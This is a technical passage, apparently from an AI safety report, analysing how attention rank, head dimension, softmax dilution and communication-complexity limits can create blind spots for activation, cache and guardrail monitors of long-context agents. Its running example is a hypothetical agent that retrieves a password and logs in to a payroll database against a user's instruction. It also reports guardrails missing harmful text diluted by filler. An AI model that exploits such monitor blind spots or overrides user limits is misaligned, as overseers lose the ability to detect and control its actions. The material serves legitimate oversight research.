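At $d_h = 128$, the correct key scores 128 and wrong keys typically score within about 11 of zero. The chance that a particular wrong key scores above 64 is at most $e^{-16}$, or about one in nine million. With 126,000 wrong keys, the chance that at least one of them exceeds 64 is at most 1.4%. If the context doubles, only $8 \ln 2 \approx 5.5$ more dimensions are needed to keep that bound the same. In general, singling out one of $m$ items requires a key dimension of order $\log m$.

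This is consistent with the rank theorem because the code leaves every wrong key with a small random score instead of matching a prescribed table. Hajra describes an extension by Likhosherstov and colleagues, who showed that a dimension of order $\log n$ can approximate any pattern in which each query attends to only a few positions. The approximation gives small positive weights to positions that should get zero, and Hajra warns that the resulting error in the head's output may grow in proportion to $n$.

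Limited rank is a bigger problem when each token has to attend to many others in a specific pattern. Hajra trained a single head to attend to a random half of the 50 preceding positions. With a head dimension of 25, the largest score needed for a given accuracy rose rapidly as the sequence grew from 100 to 2,500 tokens, and doubling the dimension reduced it substantially. GPT-2 Small showed the same trend when trained on books in sequences of about 2,000 tokens. With head dimensions of 64 and 128, the scores kept growing and 16-bit training became unstable, while with 256 and 384 they levelled off and training stayed stable. Attending to many nearby words is a different task from finding one password far back, so these results are weak evidence about whether a 128-dimensional head can find the password.

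### How many relations fit in one layer

In the code example, the query at step 900 has to contain the password's code, so the model's weights must already link a payroll login with a payroll password. A layer needs many such links to cover everything it might look up.

Adler asks how many a single layer can store. There are $m$ items and $m'$ relations, each leading from one item to another. Given any selection of the items as context, the layer must identify, for each item, which of its partners are present. The resource is the total key dimension $D_K = H d_h$, the number of heads times the dimension of each. For a model of width $D$, Adler proves that storing every possible set of $m'$ relations requires

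$$D_K = \Omega\left(\frac{m'}{D}\,\log\frac{m^2}{m'}\right),$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times".

The simplest proof counts bits. The query and key matrices contain $2 D D_K$ numbers, so with $b$ usable bits in each, the layer has about $2^{2 b D D_K}$ possible settings. The layer needs a different setting for every way of choosing $m'$ relations from the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of items. The logarithm of the number of such choices is at least about $m' \log(m^2/m')$, and dividing by the width gives the bound. Adler also proves a version that doesn't limit the number of bits but assumes bounded weights and a fixed gap between the scores of related and unrelated items.

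For example, a layer with a width and a total key dimension of 4,096, where every head has its own keys, has about 33.6 million query and key weights. If each weight holds one usable bit, the layer can store an arbitrary one-to-one matching of at most about 1.7 million items. That is more than ten times the vocabulary of a typical language model, but a model also needs to distinguish concepts and combinations of words.

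Context length doesn't appear in the bound. If the scores separate an item's partner from the rest of all $m$ items, they also separate it from the rest of any subset that includes it, because leaving items out only removes competitors. A longer transcript therefore doesn't use up key dimension unless the new text contains close competitors. For example, an agent that has read 400 passwords needs keys that differ enough to distinguish them, perhaps by the systems they open or by their positions. Adler suggests treating each combination of token and position as a separate item, which makes $m$ much larger.

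### Why several small heads reduce interference

The sign codes above assume that the head receives a clean label for each item. But a model with more items than dimensions has to store them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition, so each item's vector partly resembles many others. In Adler's construction, each head identifies an item by comparing its vector with those of all the items the head is responsible for. The correct item gives the strongest match, but every other item adds a small error to the result.

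If one head is responsible for $B$ items, the leakage adds noise of roughly $\frac{B}{D}\sqrt{d_h \log m}$, and the signal is of order $d_h$. Keeping the noise well below the signal requires

$$d_h \ge c\,\frac{B^2}{D^2}\,\log m$$

for some constant $c$. A single head that handles all $m$ items needs a dimension proportional to $(m/D)^2 \log m$. If $m/D$ heads share the work, each handles $D$ items and needs only about $\log m$ dimensions, for a total of $(m/D)\log m$. With eight times as many items as dimensions, one head would need 64 units of key dimension, whereas eight heads would need one unit each. The total for many heads matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

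The comparison applies to this construction, and Adler doesn't prove that every single-head design needs so much. It also depends on taking the highest score from any head, because adding up the raw scores of several heads would be equivalent to using one wide head. With the usual softmax, the correct key has to outweigh all the others combined, so the construction needs another factor of $\log m$.

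Adler tested the scaling by training small layers on one-to-one matchings of 64 to 512 items, using fixed vectors of 16 to 64 numbers. Performance jumped within a narrow range of total key dimension, $D_K$. The smallest $D_K$ that gave nearly perfect recovery closely followed $1.19\, m \log m / D$ ($R^2 = 0.944$). At that threshold, the best heads were narrow, with dimensions from 5 to 24 and a median of 11. A single head often failed throughout the range tested.

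A more realistic test used a complete transformer layer with GPT-2's token vectors, which were also frozen. The layer had to learn a fixed random matching of 6,144 tokens. Given a token, it had to recall that token's partner, find the partner in one of 16 slots in the context and output the other token in that slot. Attending to one position was always enough. Layers with several heads approached perfect accuracy at a total key dimension of 512. With a single head of dimension 256 or more, some training runs collapsed to almost zero accuracy and the rest got stuck near 81%. Very narrow heads also did badly, and splitting a total dimension of 64 into eight heads of dimension 8 lowered accuracy.

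### A comparison that needs every direction

Some comparisons can't be split among narrow heads. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024) study a simple search problem in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*. The input is a query vector $y$ and candidates $x_1, \dots, x_N$, all unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, and the layer must output the candidate closest to $y$. One head of dimension $d$ can do this for any number of candidates. If $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ is a large multiple of the identity matrix, the scores are proportional to $x_i \cdot y$, and the softmax puts nearly all the weight on the nearest candidate.

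Now suppose each head has dimension $r < d$. Even with only two candidates, Amsel and colleagues prove that reaching a relative squared error of $\varepsilon$ in high dimensions takes at least on the order of $(d/r)^{1/\varepsilon}$ heads. If the permitted error is below a constant divided by $d+1$, the number needed is at least a constant times

$$2^{\,d-(r+1)\log_2(2d/r)}.$$

For $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 128$, this is a constant times $2^{3{,}322}$.

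The right answer depends on the sign of $(x_1 - x_2)\cdot y$, which has small contributions from all $d$ directions, but a narrow head compares the candidates in only $r$ of them. This is especially hard with random vectors, which are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, each candidate's cosine with the query is typically around 0.016, positive or negative, so one is nearer by only a tiny margin. The sign codes avoid this problem because the correct key matches the query exactly. Finding a password resembles the code example if training has given logins and their passwords well-matched queries and keys, but it resembles the nearest-neighbour task if the model has to compare two arbitrary vectors it has never learned to relate.

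A second layer makes the task much easier, at least for two candidates. A random head of dimension 1 picks the nearer candidate slightly more than half the time. With extra dimensions to label the candidates, a second layer can output the one that most of many such heads picked. Amsel and colleagues prove that a number of heads proportional to $d^3/\varepsilon^2$ is enough.

They conjecture that adding layers doesn't solve the problem for long contexts, and that no multi-layer transformer of fixed size with heads narrower than $d$ can approximate the search for every number of candidates. Their experiments are consistent with this conjecture but can't prove it. They trained ordinary transformers to find the farthest of several points in 64 dimensions. As the number of points grew, two-layer models with full-width heads stayed accurate, while those with narrow heads got worse. With 16 points,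 extra layers narrowed the gap but didn't close it, even when the narrow-headed models had more parameters.

Kuang, Amsel and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices*, found a similar threshold in a regression task. Each prompt contained example vectors and their outputs under an unknown linear rule, and the model had to apply the rule to a new vector. Six-layer transformers with eight heads failed unless the head dimension was almost as large as the dimension of the input vectors. Replacing the usual product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ with an efficiently computed high-rank matrix removed the bottleneck, and a model with eight heads then succeeded at half the width that a model with a single full-width head needed. But Kuang and colleagues remark that language modelling doesn't seem to suffer from low rank. Their inputs were random in every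 direction, whereas text has structure that a model can learn to compress.

### Wider heads at equal cost

In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) tested the effect of head dimension directly. They trained language models from scratch that differed only in how they divided the same attention budget among heads, comparing head dimensions of 128, 256 and 512 at two model sizes, 0.6 billion and 3 billion parameters. Doubling the head dimension meant halving the number of heads, so the parameter count, computation and cache size stayed essentially the same.

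Three of every four layers attended only to the latest 512 tokens, and those layers were identical in all the models compared. Head dimension varied only in the remaining layers, which attended to the whole context. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096, then on 8 billion more in sequences of 262,144. The 3B models were then fine-tuned on example tasks.

Tokui and colleagues measured retrieval with RULER, a set of 13 synthetic tasks such as finding sentences hidden in a long text, tracking the values of variables and answering questions. They ran it at seven context lengths from 4,096 to 262,144 tokens, with 100 examples per task at each length. Scores run from 0 to 100.

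| Measure | Dimension 128 | Dimension 256 | Dimension 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads per full-attention layer, 0.6B / 3B | 16 / 32 | 8 / 16 | 4 / 8 |
| RULER, 0.6B, mean of three runs | 31.3 | 35.5 | 41.2 |
| RULER, 0.6B, lowest and highest run | 25.5 to 40.1 | 31.3 to 38.0 | 35.6 to 47.3 |
| RULER, 3B after long-context training | 35.9 | 36.7 | 50.9 |
| The same 3B models at 262,144 tokens only | 14.6 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
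| RULER, 3B after fine-tuning | 48.3 | 51.8 | 58.5 |
| Short-context tests, 3B after fine-tuning | 49.7 | 48.6 | 50.5 |

The widest heads had the best average score at every context length, for both sizes, before and after fine-tuning, though they were not the best on every task. All the models got much worse at the longest contexts. Fine-tuning raised the overall scores but slightly lowered those at 262,144 tokens.

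The benefit hardly appeared in ordinary measures of quality. Average scores on eight short-context tests and next-token prediction loss during the first stage of training both showed no clear trend. The losses for the three 3B models were 1.705, 1.704 and 1.700, so a developer choosing between these designs by loss would have had little reason to prefer wide heads. Tokui and colleagues note that most open model families add more heads as models get larger but keep the head dimension fixed.

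A larger head dimension probably helps, since the ordering is consistent across model sizes and context lengths, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Among the small models, the best run with dimension 128 scored 40.1, higher than the worst run with 512 and every run with 256. The average gap of 10 points between 128 and 512 is only about 1.8 standard errors. At 3B, each design had only one run, which is too few to measure the size of the benefit, and the largest gain, 15 points, is about the same as the spread between identical small models with dimension 128. The improvement at 3B also came almost entirely between 256 and 512.

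### Finding the token or copying its content

To separate finding a token from copying its content, Tokui and colleagues also trained small models whose keys and values had different widths, with eight heads per full-attention layer. Models with keys and queries of 512 numbers and values of 128 averaged 37.8 on RULER. Reversing the two widths gave 31.3, about the same as the standard design, which used 128 for both and had twice as many heads. Wide values alone brought no improvement in these models, which suggests that finding the right position was the main bottleneck. The runs overlapped here too, with the worst wide-key run scoring 34.0 and the best wide-value run 34.2.

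According to *DySCO* (2026), Wu and colleagues found that a small share of attention heads, typically under 5%, copy from the context. When the model generates a token, one of these retrieval heads concentrates its attention on an earlier occurrence of that token. If the share is similar in Llama-3-70B, at most about 256 of its 5,120 heads would help the agent type the password in this way. This definition covers only literal copying. *DySCO* uses another method, which identifies heads by how much attention they direct from a question to the relevant context. This method may also find heads that fetch information before the model writes anything.

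The small models of Tokui and colleagues had an average of 7.0 retrieval heads out of 96 when the head dimension was 128, 8.3 out of 48 at 256, and 6.3 out of 24 at 512. The number of retrieval heads stayed about the same as heads got wider, so retrieval used a larger share of the model's attention capacity. Multiplying the number of retrieval heads by their dimension gives about 900 key dimensions for heads of dimension 128 and 3,200 for heads of dimension 512.

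### Where the improvement came from

Wide heads might simply learn better queries and keys during long-context training. To test this, Tokui and colleagues repeated that training on the small models with all the attention matrices frozen, while the token vectors, feed-forward networks and normalisation factors could still change. As a baseline, they used the models from before long-context training, with attention scores rescaled for longer contexts.

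At the baseline, the wide models (head dimension 512) scored only 2.5 points higher than the narrow ones (128). Training with frozen attention matrices raised the wide models by 7.4 points but did not improve the narrow ones on average. Training the matrices as well added about 2 points to both. Nearly three quarters of the final 10-point gap therefore came from changes outside the attention matrices. The rest of the network had apparently learned to produce vectors that wide heads could use better.

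Other measurements didn't explain the difference. Attention was less concentrated in the narrow design, but the models with dimensions 256 and 512 had similarly concentrated attention despite their different scores. Retrieval also didn't vary consistently with how much training changed the ranking of tokens by attention weight.

The residual stream did differ. Tokui and colleagues measured its effective rank, which estimates how many directions a set of vectors uses in practice. They arranged the activations for a 32,000-token prompt in a matrix, computed its singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how strongly the activations vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and took

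$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. Models with wider heads generally had a higher effective rank in the middle layers, even before long-context training. The activations that a monitor reads therefore depend on head dimension too, but we can't infer from a higher effective rank whether any particular fact is easier to decode.

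### Many small heads or a few wide ones

Adler's results favour many narrow heads for a fixed total key dimension, while those of Tokui and colleagues favour fewer, wider ones. The two studies differ enough that both could be right.

The two studies tested different ranges of head dimension. Adler's strongest evidence is against using a single head, and the successful layers with GPT-2 vectors had head dimensions of 64 to 128 when the total dimension was 512. Tokui and colleagues started at a head dimension of 128 and never used fewer than four heads per full-attention layer. An intermediate head dimension may work best, and which one would depend on the task.

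Context length probably matters more. Adler's main experiments used contexts of 16 items, and the difficulty lay in storing many relations. RULER needs far fewer kinds of relation, but at its longest setting a head has to pick the right token out of 262,144. Adler's own analysis of softmax implies that each head then needs to be wider. For a context of $\ell$ items, the head dimension has to satisfy

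$$d_h \ge \max\left\{C_1 (\log \ell)^2,\; C_2\,\frac{B^2}{D^2}\log m\right\}.$$

The first term is the minimum dimension for any one head, however little work it has, and it is about 20 times larger for 262,144 items than for 16. The second term is the interference that favours splitting the work among heads. The constants are unknown, so we can't use the formula to tell whether a dimension of 128 is enough. The formula also assumes codes made of plus and minus ones, and a trained model can meet part of the requirement by increasing the magnitude of its queries and keys.

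Two design choices in Tokui and colleagues' models may have made this minimum matter more. They normalised every query and key, so the highest possible score before any learned scaling was $\sqrt{d_h}$, which is 11.3 for a dimension of 128 and 22.6 for 512. Learned scaling could make up the difference, but narrow heads needed more of it. They also rotated 64 numbers in each query and key to encode position. The rotation was fast enough that these numbers probably contributed little to matching content thousands of tokens away. The wide heads had 448 unrotated numbers and the narrow heads had 64, a sevenfold difference, although the full dimensions differed only fourfold. Models with other position encodings might benefit less from wide heads.

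Finally, Adler froze the token vectors, whereas much of the advantage Tokui and colleagues found came from training them and the feed-forward networks. Frozen vectors keep whatever overlaps they start with, while a full model can learn to rearrange its vectors. Running the matching task with trainable vectors and much longer contexts would help show which of these differences matters.

### When the model loses the fact too

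RULER scores the model's own answers, so when a model with narrow heads misses a sentence hidden in a long text, the model itself has failed to use that sentence. This failure isn't a blind spot as defined earlier. Narrow keys reduce the agent's abilities before they hide any of its behavior.

A monitor can still misjudge an action because the model failed to retrieve something. Suppose the user wrote at step 3 that the agent must not open the payroll database, and at step 900 the heads retrieve the password but not the instruction. The agent then opens the database, and the instruction has no influence on that choice. The activations at step 900 could be the same as they would have been without the instruction, so a monitor that reads only those activations can't distinguish this login from a permitted one. A monitor that reads the transcript could find the instruction.

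The cache-reading monitor of Oldfield and colleagues can also search for the rule, but only through the keys the model stored at step 3. If two tokens have the same key in a head, every query gives them the same score in that head, however the monitor is trained. Llama-3-70B stores 640 keys for each token, eight in each of 80 layers, so a monitor that can query all of them has many chances to find one that distinguishes the rule from the surrounding text.

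## What happens to the signal of one event as the context grows?

An attention head at step 900 can score the password above every other token and still copy very little of it. Every new token adds a positive term to the softmax's denominator, so if the password's score stays the same, its share of the attention falls. Researchers call this attention dilution or dispersion.

### Why every weight must eventually shrink

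Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that a standard transformer can't avoid dilution once the context is long enough. Assume that a head's scores always lie between two constants, $m$ and $M$, whatever the number of tokens $n$. A token's weight can't exceed the value it would have if its own score were $M$ and every term in the sum were as small as possible, so

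$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s_i}} \le \frac{e^{M}}{n\,e^{m}} = \frac{e^{M-m}}{n}.$$

Swapping $m$ and $M$ gives a lower bound of $e^{-(M-m)}/n$. Every weight, including the weight on the best match, therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

The lemma needs bounded scores, and another theorem shows that standard transformers have them. A vocabulary is finite, so all the starting vectors lie in a bounded region. Attention averages value vectors, so its output is no longer than the longest of them, and a continuous feed-forward network maps a closed, bounded region to another one. Repeating the argument layer by layer shows that queries and keys, and therefore scores, have limits that don't depend on $n$. The theorem covers only heads that attend to the whole context, which excludes, for example, a head that divides its attention among only the latest 512 tokens.

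At practical lengths the bound may be too loose to matter. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread $M-m$ in two Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average spread in Gemma 2B was 5.7, which limits any one token among 126,000 to about 0.2% of the weight. But the widest spread in that model was 14.8, which doesn't limit a single token's weight until the context reaches about 2.6 million tokens. In Gemma 7B the widest spread was 32.7, which raises that threshold to more than $10^{14}$ tokens. Heads that pick out single tokens could therefore keep their weight concentrated at any realistic length, if few other tokens score close to the top.

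### The lead that one token needs

If one token's score exceeds all the others by $\Delta$, and the others are equal, its weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-\Delta}}.$$

| Tokens in context | Weight with a lead of 10 | Lead needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 6.9 |
| 126,000 | 15% | 11.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2% | 13.8 |

For one token to receive half the attention weight in a context of $n$ tokens, its score must exceed the others' by $\ln(n-1)$, assuming the others all have the same score. Each doubling of the context raises this required gap by only about 0.69, and a model could produce the larger gap by making its queries and keys slightly larger.

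Tokens that score close to the password reduce its attention weight more than ordinary tokens do. Suppose the agent has also read 400 other credentials whose scores are only 2 below the password's. If the password's term in the sum is 1, these credentials add $400\,e^{-2} \approx 54$, while 126,000 ordinary tokens with scores 10 below add 5.7. The password's weight falls from 15% to 1.6%. The credentials make up 0.3% of the context but receive more than nine times as much attention as all the ordinary tokens together.

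### What a later activation still contains

If two runs differ only in the password, with value vectors $v$ and $v'$ and the same weight $\alpha$, the head's outputs differ by $\alpha(v-v')$. The password's effect on the residual stream is therefore proportional to $\alpha$. With a lead of 10, that effect is 44 times smaller at a million tokens than at a thousand. The rest of the head's output comes from the values of other tokens.

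A linear probe's response to the password shrinks by the same factor, while the variation from everything else in the stream remains. If the probe's scores with and without the event differ by 4 standard deviations at a thousand tokens, they differ by 0.09 at a million. For normally distributed scores, the AUROC falls from 0.998 to 0.53. This calculation assumes that the event reaches the probe through one head and that later layers don't amplify it, so the decline in a real model could be slower. (Dilution can also happen inside the probe, when it pools scores over many positions.)

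Rounding eventually removes the event's trace. Veličković and colleagues show that once a token's attention weight falls below the precision of the number format, the head's output is the same as if the token were absent. If the token's attention logit is 10 higher than the others and the value vectors are similar in size, this happens at around 5.6 million tokens in bfloat16.

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measured this effect in guardrails, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. A guardrail's label, like a probe's output, depends on the activation at the last position. The researchers hid harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text. As the total length grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of harmful passages detected fell by an average of 50 percentage points across 15 guardrails.

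Chen and colleagues used a control to separate the effect of dilution from that of length. Detection fell from 76% to 25% when they added harmless filler, but only from 85% to 68% when they filled the same space with copies of the harmful passage. In the six models they examined internally, harmless filler reduced attention from the last position to the passage by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, and the models' preference for "unsafe" over "safe" weakened as well. Multiplying attention to the passage by eight in the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured it raised detection by 6.4 points, while the same change in random heads didn't help. Removing the filler raised detection by 22.5 points, so dilution in those heads explains only part of the loss.

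### Finding one document among 10,000

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tracked dilution inside a model at nearly a million tokens. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, to find the document that answers a question and write that document's random four-digit code. Tokens in a document attend only to that document, while the question's tokens attend to every document. The attention heads at the question therefore have to retrieve the answer directly, without the intermediate steps that could pass information along in an agent's transcript.

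Training used 256 documents at a time, while the tests used 500 to 10,000, many chosen to resemble the right answers. On web search questions from a collection called MS MARCO, accuracy fell from 95.8% with 500 documents to 43.8% with 2,500, 18.8% with 5,000 and 0.2% with 10,000 (about 950,000 tokens). Part of this decline occurred because the task gets harder with more documents, and other systems declined too. A conventional search model, which turns each document into one vector, fell from 95.5% to 20.2%, and Google's Gemini-3-flash, without special training, fell from 95.0% to 16.2%.

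In layer 19, where the small model determines the first digit, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The total size of the output fell by only 36%, because content from wrong documents replaced the right document's content. A monitor reading the activation there would still detect a lot of retrieved text, but nearly all of it would be irrelevant.

The number of documents explains only a small part of this. In the six heads that did most of the retrieval, the odds of attending to the right document instead of the others fell by a factor of about 2,800. The collection grew 20 times larger, which accounts for a factor of 20. The remaining factor of 140 came from a drop in the right document's scores relative to the others'. Documents don't attend to one another, so the right document's keys hardly depend on the rest of the collection, and the query must have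 got worse. Earlier layers had probably mixed wrong documents into the activation from which layer 19 computes its query, so that dilution in one layer caused more in the next.

*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) also found attention spreading faster than the context grew. In one model, the average entropy of the attention weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread, rose from 4.44 at 8,000 tokens to 7.07 at 64,000. This is equivalent to going from attention spread evenly over 85 tokens to attention spread evenly over 1,176, a 14-fold increase for an eightfold longer context.

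With 5,000 documents, at least one head in layer 19 still ranked the right document first for 33% of questions, while the model answered only 18.8% correctly. A monitor that reads attention scores might therefore locate a document that the model fails to use, but it would need a way to tell which head was right. With 10,000 documents, at least one head in the layer ranked the right document first for only 8% of questions.

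### Scaling scores with length

One remedy makes the head's scores grow with the context. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies them by $s\ln n$, where $s$ is a learned number for each head. If the top score leads the next by $\Delta$, its weight is at least

$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,n^{-s\Delta}}.$$

When $s\Delta > 1$, the second term in the denominator goes to zero and the weight goes to 1, so a fixed lead is enough at any length. For example, a multiplier that is 1 at a thousand tokens is 2 at a million. At a million tokens, it turns a lead of 10 into 20 and raises the weight from 2.2% to 99.8%. If all the scores lie within less than $1/s$ of each other, every weight still goes to zero.

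The change added 144 parameters to a model with 162 million. After training on 1,024 tokens, the model could retrieve a seven-digit number fairly reliably from contexts about ten times that long, where the ordinary version failed. Adding the scaling after training helped less and made predictions worse in short contexts.

Scaling enlarges the lead of the highest-scoring token, even if it is the wrong one. It can also stop heads from moving any information between tokens. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified model in which every pair of tokens has the same cosine similarity $\rho$ and the multiplier is $\gamma \ln n$. The paper proves that attention becomes uniform if $\gamma < 1/(1-\rho)$, and that each token attends only to itself if $\gamma$ is above that value.

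Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that the right multiplier depends on how many rivals score near the top. If $N(t)$ tokens, including the winner, score within $t$ of the highest score, the critical scale is

$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\ln N(t)}{t}.$$

In the example with 400 rival credentials, the rivals require multiplying the scores by $\ln(401)/2 \approx 3.0$, which would give the password about half the weight. The whole context of 126,000 tokens requires a factor of only about 1.2. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) likewise finds that the keys closest to the query determine the scaling needed.

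No single formula for the multiplier fits every model. When Hayase and Karakida ran Qwen-7B-Chat beyond its training length, it predicted text best with a multiplier that grew roughly as $(\ln n)^2$ or slightly faster. The multipliers that a small GPT model learned during training grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

### Giving most tokens no weight

Other remedies give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, replace softmax with a function called entmax,

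$$\alpha_j = \left[(a-1)\,s_j - \tau\right]_+^{1/(a-1)}, \qquad a > 1,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative numbers into zero and the threshold $\tau$ makes the weights sum to one. With $a=2$ and the scores 4, 1, 1 and 0 from the earlier example, $\tau$ is 3 and the password gets all the weight, compared with 0.89 under softmax. Now add a token that scores below 3. At the old threshold its weight is zero and the other weights still sum to one, so the threshold and all the weights stay the same. A million such tokens would take nothing from the password.

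Top-k attention keeps the $k$ highest scores and applies softmax only to those. The dispersion lemma applies with $k$ in place of $n$, so weights stop shrinking once the context is longer than $k$. If the password's score leads by 10 and $k=256$, the password keeps 98.9% of the weight at any length.

Gollapudi and colleagues applied this idea to whole documents. Their model ranks the documents by attention score at layer 16, and from layer 17 on, the question attends only to the 256 highest-ranked. They also tried scaling scores with the logarithm of the number of documents, and adding an attention sink, which is a learned constant in the softmax's denominator that lets a head output less when nothing matches. The table gives accuracy in percent on the largest collections, which had 8,607 documents for Natural Questions and 10,000 for the other two.

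| Version | MS MARCO | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Attention sink | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Log-length scaling | 16.5 | 56.8 | 30.3 |
| Best 256 documents | 18.8 | 78.5 | 34.6 |
| Scaling and best 256 | 20.5 | 72.5 | 34.3 |
| Conventional search model | 20.2 | 79.5 | 39.6 |

Scaling and selection each closed most of the gap with the conventional search model. Scaling did so even though the right document still got only 2% of the attention in the main retrieval heads. The sink barely helped, because it leaves the proportions of attention between tokens unchanged.

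Selection works badly when a head needs more tokens than it keeps. Vasylenko and colleagues trained small models on 64-token inputs and tested them on longer ones. In a lookup task with 256 tokens, top-k with $k=32$ got 6.2% right, while softmax got everything right. Softmax also copied sequences of 1,024 tokens with 99.4% accuracy, while plain entmax almost always failed. Entmax with learned, length-dependent scaling got 95.3% right on the lookup task at 65,536 tokens, compared with 3.0% for softmax and 26.7% for log-length scaling. But no method could sort sequences eight times longer than those in training.

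Dilution can also affect the selection step. *DashAttention* (2026) points out that some designs average softmax weights across heads before choosing the top $k$, and that this averaging reintroduces dispersion and makes the choice noisy.

### Whether a discarded token becomes invisible

Softmax never gives a token exactly zero weight, so with unlimited precision some trace of the password always reaches the head's output. Entmax and top-k attention can give the password a weight of exactly zero. Changing its value vector then has no effect on that head's output at that position, so no monitor can recover the vector from that output.

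The zero applies only to one head and one query. Another head, or the same head at the next token, can still select the password, so a later activation loses it entirely only if every path from step 12 to that activation is blocked. Document selection blocks many paths at once. In Gollapudi and colleagues' unscaled model, the right document was not among the top 256 for about 4% of MS MARCO questions, and no head in the later layers could then read it for those questions.

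The discarding alone doesn't create a blind spot, since those heads can't use the document either. A monitor that reads the cache, like the one Oldfield and colleagues built, could make a different selection.

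## Which relations between distant events can a monitor fail to combine?

An agent might read a configuration file that contains a password during one task, then use that password at step 900 to log in to a payroll database during another. Reading the file and logging in are each ordinary, but the login is suspicious because the agent came across the password during a different task. A monitor may detect both events and still miss the relation between them.

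Communication complexity, a branch of computer science, studies how much information two parties, each holding part of an input, must exchange to answer a question about the whole. Several papers since 2023 have used it to prove limits on what attention layers can compute, and similar proofs work for some monitors.

### Two people with half a transcript each

Suppose Alice has the first half of a transcript and Bob has the second. They want to answer a question about the whole transcript. Each can do any amount of computation alone, and we count only the bits they send each other.

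Suppose there are $n$ possible items, such as passwords, and any of them may appear in either half. Alice and Bob want to know whether any item appears in both. Alice can send Bob one bit per item to tell him which ones she has, so $n$ bits are enough. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) relies on a 1979 theorem by Andrew Yao that no method can always be right with fewer than $n$ bits.

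There are $2^n$ cases in which Bob has exactly the items that Alice lacks, and the right answer in all of them is no. If Alice and Bob exchange fewer than $n$ bits, two of these cases must produce the same messages. Suppose Alice has items 1 and 2 and Bob has item 3 in one case, while Alice has item 1 and Bob has items 2 and 3 in the other. If Alice gets her items from the first case and Bob gets his from the second, each receives the same messages as before, so they again answer no, even though both now have item 2. Any two such cases differ in some item, so one of the two ways of mixing them gives a wrong answer.

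Allowing occasional errors reduces the communication needed by only a constant factor. Some other questions need much less communication. To check whether the two halves are identical, for example, Alice can send a random 64-bit fingerprint of her half, which will expose almost any difference.

### One attention layer as a short message

The earlier bit count for one layer came from two sums in each head, the sum $N$ of the weighted values and the sum $Z$ of the weights. Each sum splits into a part from Alice's tokens and a part from Bob's. If Alice knows the query at a position $t$, she can compute her parts for every head and send them to Bob in $H(d_h+1)p$ bits. Bob adds his own parts, divides $N$ by $Z$ in each head, and computes the rest of the layer. If a question requires a longer message from Alice, no choice of weights lets the layer answer it at position $t$.

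*Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar bound for any division of the tokens, not just one down the middle. Alice could hold the odd positions and Bob the even ones, for example. In this version, Alice and Bob first exchange their highest scores and subtract the larger from every score, which keeps the exponentials from overflowing.

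### Pairs are cheap and triples are expensive

Sanford and colleagues apply this to two tasks on a list of $N$ whole numbers. In pair detection, the layer must mark each number whose sum with some number in the list is a multiple of $M$. In triple detection, it must mark each number whose sum with two others is a multiple of $M$.

A single attention head with only three-dimensional queries and keys can detect pairs of numbers whose sum is a multiple of $M$. The construction places the numbers on a clock face with $M$ hours and gives $x$ and $y$ the score $c\cos(2\pi(x+y)/M)$. On a 12-hour clock, 5 and 7 add up to 12 and score $c$, while 5 and 6 score only $0.87c$. An extra blank token always scores $c$, so it receives nearly all the attention when there is no match and at most half when there is one. The head then outputs a number near 0 if there is no match and about a half or more if there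 is one.

This uses very few dimensions but requires enormous scores. The proof sets $c = M^2\log(6N)$, which is about 8.7 million when $M$ and $N$ are both 1,000. The widest spread of scores that Veličković and colleagues measured in Gemma was 33. A trained model would more plausibly use longer keys, such as the sign codes described earlier.

For triples, Sanford and colleagues prove that one layer fails if $H d_h p \le cN/\log\log N$ for some constant $c$, so its size must grow almost in proportion to the length of the list. The proof turns the shared-item question into a list of numbers:

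1. Put 0 at the first position, and number the possible items from 2 upwards.
2. For each item $i$, Alice writes $i$ if she has it and 1 if she doesn't.
3. For each item $i$, Bob writes $M-i$ if he has it and 1 if he doesn't.

Take $M = 100$ and items 2, 3 and 4. If Alice has 2 and 4, she writes 2, 1, 4. If Bob has 3 and 4, he writes 1, 97, 96. The full list is 0, 2, 1, 4, 1, 97, 96, and $0 + 4 + 96 = 100$ because both have item 4. Without a shared item, the 0 belongs to no triple. (The three positions must be different, since three copies of the 0 would otherwise count.)

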